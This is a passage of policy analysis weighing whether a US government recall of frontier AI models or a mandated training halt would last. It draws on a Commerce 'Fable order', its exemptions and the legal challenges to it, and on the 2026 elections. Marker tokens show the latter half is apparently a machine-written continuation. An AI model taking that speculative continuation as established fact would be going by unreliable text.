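A recall of all frontier models would probably shrink within weeks, while a training halt could last much longer if the agency had a sound legal basis for it.

The Fable order is the best evidence that the government would quickly retreat from a suspension. Besides Legion's lawsuit, it prompted a congressional letter that, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, asked Commerce for the legal and technical basis of its decision. It also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models for safety. Commerce began granting exemptions after 14 days, even though customers could still use other companies' models. If every company's models were unavailable, hospitals, banks and the government's own agencies would all ask for exemptions at once, and officials would find it hard to refuse. But nobody has shown that such pressure ended the Fable order.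 The reaction of Fable's customers is also a poor guide to a training halt, because they had lost a product they were using.

A training halt would not affect those customers. The leading American developers would stop together, which would remove much of their fear of falling behind one another, and some have already paused training by choice. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, so supporters of stricter AI laws will have more influence from January. These are good reasons to think a halt could last six months, but none comes from a case where a government stopped several developers' training. The companies that paused chose when to do so and could resume when they liked. The Trump administration still prefers voluntary commitments, and the president could veto a bill that created the power to order a halt.
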